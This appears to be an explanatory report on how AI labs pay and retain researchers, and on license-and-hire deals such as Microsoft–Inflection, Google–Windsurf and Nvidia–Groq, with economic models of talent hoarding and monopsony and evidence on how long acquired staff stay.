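Labs have shortened the wait before new employees' first shares vest, known as the cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove it altogether. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) adds that xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the change as a way to compete for engineers.

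Removing the vesting cliff makes a job more attractive but also easier to leave. If the shares vested monthly from the start, a researcher who left after five months would keep 5,000 instead of none. The researcher who leaves after 18 months would still lose 30,000 unvested shares.

Employers have other ways to keep people:

- **Retention grants.** An ordinary grant holds an employee less tightly as it vests, so employers add new shares on a later schedule. If the lab gave the researcher another 10,000 shares after 18 months, leaving straight away would cost $12 million instead of $9 million.
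- **Counter-offers.** The employer matches a rival's offer. This is cheaper than raising everyone's pay, but it gives the rest of the staff a reason to look for outside offers. Amodei refused to do it in 2025. He said that if Zuckerberg's dart happened to hit one person's name, that person shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.
- **Employee share sales.** A private lab buys back some of its employees' shares, or finds investors who will, so that people can get cash without resigning. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Former employees could take part too, so someone who had already served two years would not have lost this chance by leaving.

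OpenAI used share sales on a larger scale than Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*. OpenAI also raised pay in response to Meta's campaign.

### Before and after a listing

An approaching stock market listing gives staff a reason to stay, because their unvested shares may soon be worth much more and be much easier to sell. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Benson said that Anthropic lost very few people before its listing because staff understood what they might give up.

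Paper gains can explain only part of why Anthropic's staff stay. At the end of September 2026, staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, of which about $73 billion had already vested. Leaving would normally put only the remaining $46 billion or so at risk, along with any other unvested shares. Anthropic also kept most of its staff in its early years, when a listing was far off.

A lock-up usually stops insiders from selling shares for three to six months after a company goes public, but Anthropic chose a looser arrangement. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its annual results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The seven founders can't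 sell most of their shares for a year.

A lock-up delays when researchers can sell their shares but doesn't require them to stay at the company. Financial Express's *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists former employees among the people who can sell in the first stages, so a researcher can resign and still sell vested shares later.

Once employees can sell their shares, they need the job less. Hill estimates that as many as 2,800 Anthropic employees each hold shares worth more than $10 million, which would be enough to start a company, take a lower-paid research post or stop working. The estimate comes from a model and includes some unvested shares. Another firm, Sacra, used a lower company valuation and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested shares.

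A listed lab also loses one of its attractions for recruits, because it can no longer offer shares ahead of a listing. OpenAI still can, since it has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. But at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its shares are very unlikely to multiply as Anthropic's early ones did. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so any wave of departures is still a prediction.

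### Whether a few people are worth such sums

A $100 million bonus would be nearly six times the median pay of chief executives at large listed American companies in 2024, based on a figure from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Defenders of such offers usually argue that the companies have far more at stake. Barron's' *AI Developers for $100 Million?* calls the sum a small price if Zuckerberg believes Meta's future depends on AI. A $300 million package spread over four years costs $75 million a year, about what a researcher would have saved Anthropic by cutting its 2025 computing bill by 1%.

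That calculation shows that such pay could be worthwhile, but it doesn't help a lab predict which researchers will earn it back. Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over a year, by thezvi's reading of its prospectus, but that average is a poor guide to what one more researcher would add. A bidding war also reflects what rivals are willing to pay, and two labs that overestimate the same person can push the price well above that person's value to either of them. The people with the largest offers may also be no better than less famous colleagues, as Amodei's remark about the dart suggests.

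Some researchers doubt that their high pay will last because, Axios reports, they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of building new models, which would weaken their bargaining power. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, says that even very successful clients often ask her what would happen if their luck changed. Someone with that worry would value cash now more than shares that vest over four years, and so would find Meta's front-loaded offers especially tempting.

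The labs are trying to automate AI research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Partial automation could nevertheless raise the pay of a few researchers for a while. If one researcher directs thousands of AI agents, their choice of experiments matters more, and rival labs have more reason to bid for that researcher.

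## How a license-and-hire deal works

A large company that wants to hire a startup's researchers together can buy the whole startup in an acqui-hire, or it can make a license-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the startup's technology and hires its researchers but leaves the company independent. Microsoft made the first prominent license-and-hire deal in March 2024, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar deals. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls them "pracquisitions" because each is practically an acquisition. An acqui-hire and a license-and-hire deal can give the large company much the same team, but the money goes to different people.

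### What each side agrees to

In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer gets only the right to use the startup's models, code and patents, whereas in an acqui-hire it acquires them along with the company. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to other customers. Hutchinson doubts that this freedom is worth much once the founding engineers have gone.

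The buyer may not need the technology it licenses. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people working on AI at Google didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI. But the license also protects the new hires, who might otherwise infringe their old employer's rights by building something similar. Investors could also sue the startup's directors for letting the founders leave for nothing, and Hutchinson argues that the license fee in effect buys off those claims.

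A company that buys a startup acquires the staff's employer, though it may keep only some of the staff. In a license-and-hire deal, each person who moves resigns and accepts a separate job offer, so anyone can refuse. This can leave founders negotiating for their company and for themselves at the same time. Two former engineers at the chip startup Groq allege that its founder and its president negotiated with Nvidia in both roles in 2025, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq's “It's Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*.

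The startup often also signs a release, a promise not to sue over the hiring. Without one, it might accuse the buyer of luring away its staff or the founders of breaking their duties to the company. In an acqui-hire, the buyer owns the startup and so controls any such claims, but in a license-and-hire deal it often pays separately for the release, as American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains.

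The buyer in an acqui-hire pays the startup's shareholders. Investors usually have a liquidation preference, the right to recover the money they put in before founders and staff receive anything. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the startup, and the board decides how much to pass on to shareholders, either as a dividend or by buying back shares. The usual rules for a sale may not apply, because nobody has bought the company.

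Investors have started to respond to these deals. *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, an article by the venture investor Heavybit, reports that the American venture industry's model contracts are gaining clauses on technology transfers and on founders who leave for jobs with a large buyer. Hutchinson suggests letting investors veto such a deal or start an auction for the company when someone proposes one.

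Hutchinson stresses that acqui-hires treat all shareholders alike. According to Heavybit, most of the money in older deals went to the founders through retention packages, while investors got back somewhere between nothing and their original investment. Both can be true, because a buyer can pay every shareholder the same low price per share and spend most of its money on salaries and bonuses.

After an acqui-hire, the buyer often shuts down the product. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, also by an investor, gives the example of dozens of small startups Facebook bought in the 2010s. After a license-and-hire deal, the startup continues operating with its technology, customers and remaining staff, but it has to find new leaders.

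### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, and investors valued the company at $4 billion that year. The fullest public account of what happened next is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers. The CMA found that Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots and had struggled to keep increasing its number of users.

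Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money, and Reid Hoffman, one of Inflection's founders, sat on Microsoft's board. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with his co-founder Karén Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Microsoft also made an offer to someone whom Inflection had recruited but who hadn't started work there.

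Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay $620 million for the license and about $30 million for the release. This split comes from one unnamed person in a Bloomberg story that Daily Maverick (2024) republished. The CMA removed the sums from its decision but described the other terms. Inflection and its shareholders both signed the release, giving up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft enlarged its existing credit line to Inflection and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to temporarily lend back some of the people it had just hired, because Inflection's new staff needed their help.

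Accounts of the license's purpose differ. The Decoder reported that it was mainly to let Microsoft offer Inflection's models through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its new employees to be able to use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft also said it hadn't wanted to buy Inflection outright because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and no use for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported these reasons "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the published decision leaves out.

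Investors in Inflection's first large round were to receive 1.5 times their investment and those in the 2023 round 1.1 times, and both groups could keep their shares, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. The 2023 investors had put their money in only about nine months earlier, so their 10% gain works out at roughly 14% a year.

Hutchinson puts the two rounds at $225 million and $1.3 billion. Paying all the investors at the promised rates would have cost about $1.77 billion, and Microsoft's $650 million covered just over a third of that. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* says that Inflection would also use its remaining cash, and Daily Maverick reported that the company was asking CoreWeave, its cloud supplier, for a partial refund. Those two sources would have had to provide the other $1.1 billion or so. That is a lot for a company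 that had been training its own models, so some investors, perhaps including Microsoft, may not have taken the payout.

### The deals that followed

Amazon's deal with Adept, a startup building AI agents, is the hardest to price. Founder Collective puts the license fee at around $25 million, but Hutchinson reports that investors recovered the $414 million they had put in. A $25 million fee would cover only 6% of that, so either Adept had spent very little of its money or Amazon paid much more than the reported fee.

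Reports disagree about whether Google also bought shares in Character.AI. Hutchinson writes that Google invested directly in the startup. 이's Korean newspaper article, *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’*, reports that Google took no stake, which is also Google's position. In August 2024, Amazon announced that it had licensed models from the robotics startup Covariant and hired its three founders and about a quarter of its staff. Amazon did not publish a price.

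Meta's deal with Scale AI was a variant in which Meta bought 49% of the company. At a $29 billion valuation, that stake is worth about $14.2 billion, which some accounts round up to $15 billion. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to investors than a plain license because Meta also gains if Scale does well.

Nvidia has used the structure three times, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). Reports put its Groq deal at either $17 billion or $20 billion. According to the former Groq engineers' lawsuit, Nvidia paid $17 billion for the license and promised the people it hired another $3 billion in its own stock, which would explain the difference.

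| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | Disputed or unclear | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $25 million for the license | The founders and about two thirds of the staff | Disputed: investors reportedly recovered $414 million | Founder Collective, Hutchinson, American Action Forum |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.5 billion to $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some researchers | Disputed: the price, and whether Google bought shares | Founder Collective, Hutchinson, 이 |
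| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Not published | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | The price | Amazon's announcement |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14 billion to $15 billion for a 49% stake | Alexandr Wang, the chief executive | Variant: Meta bought shares | Hutchinson, Founder Collective |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and the core researchers | Whether the sum includes the new employees' pay | Founder Collective, 이 |
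| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock | Rochan Sankar, the chief executive, and other key staff | The split between license and pay | Hutchinson |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, the founder, and most of the engineers | Disputed: the higher figure probably includes $3 billion in stock for new hires | National Law Review |
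| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion for the license and $1 billion for shares | Job offers to 109 staff; the founders stayed | How many accepted | Dina |

These prices varied widely relative to the money each startup had raised. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft paid roughly 43 cents for each dollar investors had put in. Enfabrica, which makes networking chips, got about $3.50 per dollar raised. Windsurf had raised about $243 million, according to Heavybit, and Google paid nearly $10 per dollar. Heavybit describes the Inflection and Adept deals as soft landings for startups whose products hadn't caught on, and says Google paid a premium for Windsurf's team, which worked in a field that was about to grow.

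Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, had a promising team but not enough computing power. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* relays a Wall Street Journal account of the company's letter to shareholders. Late in 2025, Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Nvidia then licensed the "Model Factory", the software Poolside had used to build its models.

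Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Poolside has a better case than Inflection would have had, because Poolside's three founders stayed. Nvidia also bought shares at a price that valued Poolside at $12 billion before the new investment. That seems high for a company that had just offered more than a hundred of its staff to another employer, but the figure may include some or all of the $6 billion fee.

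Nvidia may do another such deal, with Reflection AI. The Financial Times reported in October that the two companies were in early talks and that an acqui-hire was one possibility, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

### How Google and Cognition divided Windsurf

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. A purchase would have kept the founders, staff, product and customers together under one owner. The talks failed, and Google made its own deal with Windsurf almost immediately.

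On Friday 11 July, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and its core researchers left for Google DeepMind. Google paid about $2.4 billion and got a non-exclusive license to some of Windsurf's technology, but no shares in the company or control over it. The new hires were to develop software that writes and corrects code by itself, for use in Google's Gemini models.

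Most of Windsurf's employees weren't part of the deal. The company still had a product, more than 350 business customers and annual revenue of $82 million, but its leaders had left. The most recent recruits reportedly received nothing from Google's payment. Windsurf's investors got money back, though Founder Collective says the later ones earned less than venture investors usually hope for.

On Monday 14 July, Cognition, a competing maker of AI programming tools, agreed to buy what was left of the company. It acquired the product, intellectual property, brand and customers, and took on the sales, product and engineering staff who hadn't gone to Google. Founder Collective credits Cognition with rescuing the employees.

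The non-exclusive license mattered more here than one would expect from Hutchinson's general argument. Windsurf still owned its software and could sell it to Cognition, a Google competitor, three days after Google had licensed part of it. An exclusive license would have left Cognition with much less to buy. But the employees were also lucky that another buyer appeared, because Google's deal didn't guarantee one.

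### Where $1 billion would go

Suppose investors own 50% of a startup, the founders and the researchers a buyer wants together own 30%, and other employees own the remaining 20%. Half of those other employees' shares have not vested, but everyone else's have. The company has no debts, and the investors put in less than $500 million, so they gain nothing by using their liquidation preference.

If a buyer pays $1 billion for the whole company, the investors receive $500 million, the founders and the researchers the buyer wants receive $300 million, and the other employees receive $200 million. Those other employees get half of their money at once, for their vested shares. Buyers often replace unvested shares with cash or stock that vests on the old schedule, so the remaining $100 million goes to those who stay long enough to earn it.

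If the buyer instead pays $1 billion for a license and the board distributes all of it, the money goes to the 90% of shares that have vested, and the unvested shares receive nothing. Investors get 50/90 of it, or $556 million, and the founders and hired researchers get $333 million. The employees left behind get $111 million, which is $89 million less than in a sale, while everyone else gets more. Those employees may still hold their unvested shares, but the company no longer has cash or its founders.

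The board could keep $200 million to run the business, which would cut each of these payments by a fifth and leave the unvested shares with some value. The buyer could also move money from the fee into pay for its new employees. If it copied the reported Groq terms, it would pay $850 million for the license and $150 million in stock to the people it hired.

A license fee is also income for the startup, which may owe tax on it before paying anything to shareholders. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on an $850 million fee would be about $178 million, though past losses could reduce it.

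| Who receives the money | Purchase of the company | License, whole fee distributed | License with the Groq split and 21% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $500 million | $556 million | $373 million |
| Founders and hired researchers, for their shares | $300 million | $333 million | $224 million |
| Founders and hired researchers, as new pay | – | – | $150 million |
| Other employees, vested shares | $100 million | $111 million | $75 million |
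| Other employees, unvested shares | $100 million, over time | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax | – | – | $178 million |

With the Groq split and the tax, the founders and hired researchers receive $374 million in all, slightly more than the investors, who own much more of the company. This can happen even when all shares are treated the same, because the founders and researchers get the extra money from their new jobs. A buyer may offer similar pay packages after an ordinary acquisition.

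In an ordinary sale for $1 billion, investors who had put in $1 billion or more would receive the entire price through their liquidation preference, and founders and staff would receive nothing for their shares. Founder Collective thinks Inflection's employees probably got nothing from its deal with Microsoft. An ordinary sale at the same price would probably have left them with nothing too, since Microsoft paid $650 million and Inflection's investors had put in about $1.5 billion.

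The price in the Groq deal was high enough for everyone to share in it, but two former engineers sued the company's directors and officers in Delaware on 2 October 2026. They allege that the deal's structure cost about $3.5 billion in double taxation, close to 21% of the $17 billion fee. They also say that insiders received their unvested shares early while ordinary employees' unvested options were cancelled, and that shareholders never got to vote on the deal.

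The plaintiffs say Groq looked for other bidders only after Nvidia had the license and permission to recruit the engineers. Groq approached 36 parties and got no compelling offer for the remaining business. It then distributed the license money and bought out its minority shareholders at a price that allegedly valued the remaining business at little or nothing. About eight weeks later, investors valued that business at $3.5 billion.

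The $3.5 billion overstates what the minority shareholders lost. It includes the $350 million that investors had just put in, and probably much of an earlier $650 million. Without either sum, the business would still be worth about $2.5 billion. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, is less convinced by the complaint about the $3 billion for new hires, because buyers in ordinary acquisitions commonly pay key employees extra. His objection addresses only one of the plaintiffs' points and doesn't explain why the continuing business seemed to gain so much value within two months.

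### The companies left behind

Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive on the day Microsoft announced its hires. Inflection turned to helping other companies train and adapt AI models, and in August 2024 it said it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power. It gave up most of its original plans, but Founder Collective goes too far in describing it as effectively dissolved. The CMA decided the deal counted as a merger but would not substantially reduce competition.

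Adept was left with about 20 of its more than 60 employees. It gave up its original aim of building AI with human-level general abilities and instead made business tools based on freely available models. Both companies stayed legally independent, but they could no longer compete at the frontier without the people who had built their models.

Character.AI used the license money from Google to buy out its investors, pay the employees who stayed and give them shares in the restructured company, which they came to control. The payment was large enough to do this, and the board chose to share it. Remaining staff don't have to lose out in a license deal, but the board decides whether they do, and its leading members may be about to leave for another employer.

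OpenAI and Google, Scale AI's largest customer, ended their contracts with Scale because they worried that Meta, as a shareholder, would learn about their confidential work, according to *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* (Singh, 2026). By March 2026, Wang was running one of Meta's AI labs while Meta set up a separate lab for applied AI, Heavybit reports.

Groq continued as an independent business under new leadership. Nvidia joined the funding round that valued Groq at $3.5 billion, so it now owns part of the company whose engineers it hired. The US Justice Department has reportedly asked Nvidia for information about the original deal. Poolside plans to pay the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so they would recover much of their money while the founders carry on.

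### What Google's payment did not buy

Google paid as much as $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal and kept Shazeer for about 22 months before he left for OpenAI.

Google's fee went to Shazeer's startup and its shareholders, and it could not oblige him to stay at Google. Only the terms of his new job, such as shares he would lose by leaving, could give him a reason to stay. OpenAI could hire him without making a deal with Google. Founders can also resign after a company buys their startup, but the buyer keeps the product and the customers.

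Google got nearly two years of Shazeer's work on Gemini while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and it brought back De Freitas and other researchers in the same deal. It may well think the deal was worth the money. Google also has a license to Character.AI's technology, but the CMA's reasoning about Inflection suggests that the license will be worth less every year, because AI models go out of date quickly without the people who built them to improve them.

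## Why firms buy teams, and who gains and loses

OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer without paying Google anything, so it isn't obvious why Google paid as much as $2.7 billion in a deal with his startup two years earlier. A firm that only wants the people could offer them jobs and leave their investors with nothing. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke start from this puzzle in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (2023). They mention an older answer by the legal scholars Coyle and Polsky, who pointed to social norms under which founders who abandon their investors damage their reputation. The legal releases in recent deals suggest that fear of lawsuits matters too.

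Economists have also proposed that a firm may buy a team for less innocent reasons, either to keep it away from a competitor or to avoid bidding against the startup for its staff.

### Keeping a team from a rival

The economists Benkert, Letina and Liu call the first motive talent hoarding. Their model has two competing firms and a startup that sells to a different market, so buying the startup doesn't remove a competitor. The buyer closes the startup and puts its staff to work on its own products. This makes the buyer more efficient, so the other firm earns less.

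Suppose two rivals each earn 10, and a startup that would earn 3 on its own can be bought for 3. If one rival buys the team, it earns 12 minus the price, or 9, and the other rival's earnings fall to 7. When the other rival wouldn't buy the team, buying is a mistake, because the firm ends up with 9 instead of 10. But if the other rival would otherwise buy it, the choice is between 9 and 7, so buying is better.

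Suppose also that the two firms decide at the same moment, and that a coin toss picks the buyer if both bid. One firm's earnings are then:

| | The rival does not bid | The rival bids |
|---|---|---|
| This firm does not bid | 10 | 7 |
| This firm bids | 9 | 8 on average |

If neither firm expects the other to bid, neither gains by bidding, and both keep 10. If each expects the other to bid, each does better by bidding too, and one ends up with a team that isn't worth its price. Both outcomes are stable because neither firm can do better by changing only its own decision. The second is wasteful because the two rivals and the startup's owners earn a total of 19, compared with 23 if nobody buys the team.

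The main version of the hoarding model requires some chance that the team is worth its price to the second firm, and these numbers leave that out. In that version the firms decide in turn, so the second firm has no rival left to fear and buys only if the team is worth its price. In the example it never is, so the first firm can predict that the second won't buy, and it doesn't buy either.

The fear that a rival will buy the team returns if the team might suit that rival unusually well. In the model, each firm knows whether the team is a good match for itself but not for the other. Suppose a badly matched buyer earns 12, as before, and a well-matched one earns 15, which leaves 12 after the price. The other firm falls to 7 if the buyer is well matched and to 8 if it isn't. These numbers meet the model's conditions that only a good match is worth the price and that a good match hurts the other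 firm more than a bad one does.

A badly matched first firm gets 9 by buying. If it waits, it gets 7 when the rival is well matched and 10 when the rival isn't. If λ is the chance that the rival is well matched, waiting is worth

10 − 3λ

on average, so the firm buys once λ reaches 1/3. At 20%, waiting is worth 9.4 and the firm leaves the team alone. At 50%, waiting is worth only 8.5 and it buys out of fear. Each outcome occurs for some values of λ, but never both for the same value, apart from a tie at exactly 1/3.

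The two outcomes can coexist in another version of the model, in which neither firm knows whether the other has already had its chance to buy. With λ again at 20%, a badly matched firm that expects its rival to buy regardless will buy, because buying is worth 9 and waiting 7.8. If it expects its rival to buy only a good match, it will wait, because waiting is then worth about 9.7. (Waiting is worth slightly more than 9.4 here because the rival may already have looked at the team and passed.) So the simple table describes a possible result of the model, provided the firms are unsure who looked at the startup first.

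Hoarding isn't always bad for customers. They lose the startup's product, but a more efficient buyer may offer them something better or cheaper. If good matches help customers and bad ones hurt them, these purchases harm customers on average only when λ is in a middle range, high enough to cause hoarding but too low for most purchases to be good matches. A regulator would need to know λ to tell whether the purchases are harmful on average, and it probably wouldn't know it.

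Some features of the AI market fit the hoarding model. There are only a few frontier labs, and in the model hoarding disappears when the number of competitors becomes very large. A buyer can't resell people, but it can license or resell technology, so it has no reason to hoard the technology. The non-exclusive licenses in the AI deals are consistent with this.

Other features of these deals fit the hoarding explanation badly. Inflection and Character.AI made chatbots, so they were already competing with their buyers to some extent. They were also well known, and when both rivals can bid openly for the same startup, a well-matched firm usually outbids a badly matched one. In the example, the well-matched firm would pay up to 7 and the other up to 5. Hoarding also becomes too expensive if the startup's owners can bargain for a large part of the gains, as Windsurf's apparently could.

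Facebook bought Sam Lessin's file-sharing startup, Drop.io, in 2010. In 2024 he told CNBC that technology companies had been hoarding talent, but he was explaining layoffs. Explanations of the motives behind the AI deals are mostly guesswork. A high price isn't enough to identify the motive, because a firm might pay it to get a team it badly needs or to keep that team from someone else.

### Avoiding a bidding war for the staff

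Bar-Isaac and colleagues need only one buyer for their model. They assume that the buyer has no interest in the startup's product, and that few employers can make full use of a specialist. The employee enjoys working at the startup, perhaps because of its mission or the freedom it offers, and would lose that enjoyment at a large company. They also assume that no employer can pay less than a certain wage.

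Suppose the employee produces 10 at the startup and would produce 12 at the buyer. Working at the startup is worth an extra 3 to her, and the lowest wage is 2.

If the buyer tries to hire her directly, it can offer at most 12. The startup can match that with a wage of 9, since she values working there at 3. She stays and is 12 better off in total, while the startup's owners keep 1.

If the buyer approaches the owners first, there is no bidding war for the employee. The startup could then keep 8 by paying her the lowest wage, so the buyer offers the owners 8 and they accept. The buyer then pays her the lowest wage, 2, because no other employer is left to bid for her. The buyer makes 12 − 8 − 2 = 2, the owners get 8 instead of 1, and the employee gets 2 instead of 12. The three are also worse off in total, because she was worth 13 at the startup, counting her enjoyment, and is worth only 12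 at the buyer.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues argue that buying a firm for its team creates a monopsony, a market with a single employer. They propose that the buyer purchases the firm because paying its investors is cheaper than paying its staff. In this model the harm comes from the hiring itself, which weakens the usual defence that such deals are merely a way to hire.

The threat of poaching can make things worse by moving an employee to a job where she produces less. Suppose she doesn't especially enjoy working at the startup, and produces 10 there but only 8 at the buyer. If the owners refuse to sell and the buyer tries to poach her, the owners will have to pay her 8 to keep her. That would leave them with 2, so they will accept a price of 2. The buyer then pays her the lowest wage of 2 and keeps 4 of the 8 she produces as profit.

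Bar-Isaac and colleagues also consider a team of two people who are useless without each other. A buyer that recruits directly has to win over only one of them, and it picks the one less attached to the startup. The other then has no working startup to stay for. Hiring a founder first and letting the researchers follow might work in much the same way. In the team version of the model, buying the company is still cheaper than recruiting directly, because the buyer doesn't have to compensate anyone for leaving.

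If people work independently and the buyer needs only some of them, recruiting directly can be cheaper, because buying the firm means paying for everyone. With the numbers above, and people who would each produce more than 13 at the buyer, direct hiring is the better choice when the buyer can use less than 8/11 of the staff, or about 73%.

The wage prediction doesn't match what has happened to leading AI researchers. Nvidia reportedly promised the people it hired from Groq $3 billion in stock, which is well above the lowest wage. These researchers had several possible employers, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues accept that competition between buyers would weaken the motive they describe. The model is more plausible for less famous staff, who may have had only one serious offer when their startup was losing its leaders. Even they could refuse the offer in a license-and-hire deal and look elsewhere,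 so the buyer's power over them depends on how many other labs are hiring.

### The case for these deals

A team may be more productive at a larger company because it can use the company's chips. Training a frontier model takes computing power that few startups can afford, as Poolside found.

Firms also have good reasons to hire a team together. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, notes that people who have worked together for years become more productive as a group, and cites research in which losing one member of a founding team or a team of inventors hurt the others' performance for a long time. Outsiders find it hard to tell who contributed what, so a lab that poached three people from a successful team could easily choose the wrong ones.

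The deals also repay investors, and the prospect of repayment may get more startups funded. Suppose an investor considers putting $100 million into a lab that has a 10% chance of making that stake worth $800 million and is otherwise worthless. The expected return is $80 million, so the investor declines. If 30% of the failures instead ended in a deal that returned the $100 million, the expected return would rise by $27 million to $107 million, and the investor would fund the lab.

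That argument is sound but incomplete. An ordinary acquisition would repay investors too, and researchers don't always need a new employer to get more chips. Anthropic obtained computing power from Amazon and Google by selling them shares and buying their services, and it kept its staff. Inflection and Adept probably couldn't have done the same on good terms, because investors had less confidence in their products. The case for these deals is therefore strongest for startups that were likely to fail anyway.

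The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in contrast that people accept lower pay at startups partly because they expect to share in a successful sale. That expectation weakens if buyers pay only investors and a few chosen employees. An engineer who thinks there is an even chance of being left out of any payout should value the same options at about half as much, so the startup will have to offer more salary or more shares. The deals could therefore make startups easier to fund but harder to staff. The young labs that The Economist counted had raised $23 billion over two years, so the deals haven't scared investors off, but enthusiasm for AI alone could explain the funding.

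### How long acquired staff stay

The best evidence comes from older acquisitions of technology startups. Kim used US Census records on 3,700 such acquisitions between 1990 and 2011. He compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching them by earnings, age and sex. He left out founders, very early employees and anyone who didn't work for the buyer for at least two quarters.

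In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave. Census records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. But the acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as the regular hires who left, which suggests that mass dismissals weren't the main cause.

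Kim thinks the difference arises because acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. To test this, he scored each company by the share of its former employees who had gone to startups rather than established firms. He treats a startup scoring higher than its buyer as a sign of poor fit, and acquired workers left more often in those cases. Regular hires who had moved between similarly mismatched companies did not leave more often, presumably because they knew what they were choosing. Higher earners were especially likely to leave, and buyers with more acquisition experience were better at keeping people.

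Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result with different data, combining two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies with more than 30 million résumés. They again matched acquired employees to people the same buyers had hired directly. According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues' summary, acquired employees stayed 1.75 years on average and direct hires 3.1 years. The gap was wider for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, so buyers tended to lose the people they had probably wanted most.

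In a smaller study, Chatterji and Patro used press releases and internet searches to find 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013. About 90% of the staff who moved stayed for more than a year, compared with 66% in Kim's study. One reason for the difference may be that Kim's study and Ng and Stuart's both counted all startup acquisitions, including those in which the buyer mainly wanted a product. Another possible reason is that companies don't usually announce acqui-hires they expect to go badly.

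How a buyer treats the team seems to matter. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), a later version of the Census study, found a smaller gap when the founders stayed together, workers had been at the startup for longer, and the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. *Acqui-hires* (Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir, 2023) looked at deals in which the buyer absorbed the team. Buyers were more likely to keep a team whole and give its founder a high position when the team's know-how was disruptive. Founders tended to leave early when the arrangement didn't suit the know-how, for example when a buyer split up a disruptive team.

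These results transfer only partly to AI labs. Kim blames departures on employees' lack of choice. In a license-and-hire deal each person accepts a job offer, which gives them some choice, though a researcher whose colleagues are all leaving may not feel free to refuse. The pay is also far higher than anything in the older data. Chatterji and Patro's typical deals involved about six people and mostly cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million, while Microsoft paid nearly 90 times the top of that range for Inflection's license and release. Large unvested stock grants should keep people longer, but leading AI researchers also have unusually good outside offers, and in the older studies the people with the best prospects were the ones who left. Shazeer's 22 months at Google are close to Ng and Stuart's average of 21, but this is only one case.

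The studies by Kim and by Ng and Stuart tracked jobs, so they don't show how many of the startups' projects survived. Karim and colleagues note that buyers in acqui-hires want the people, not the product, and so have little reason to continue it. Even a product the buyer keeps separate may not last. Snap ran the map app Zenly almost independently after buying it but later shut it down.

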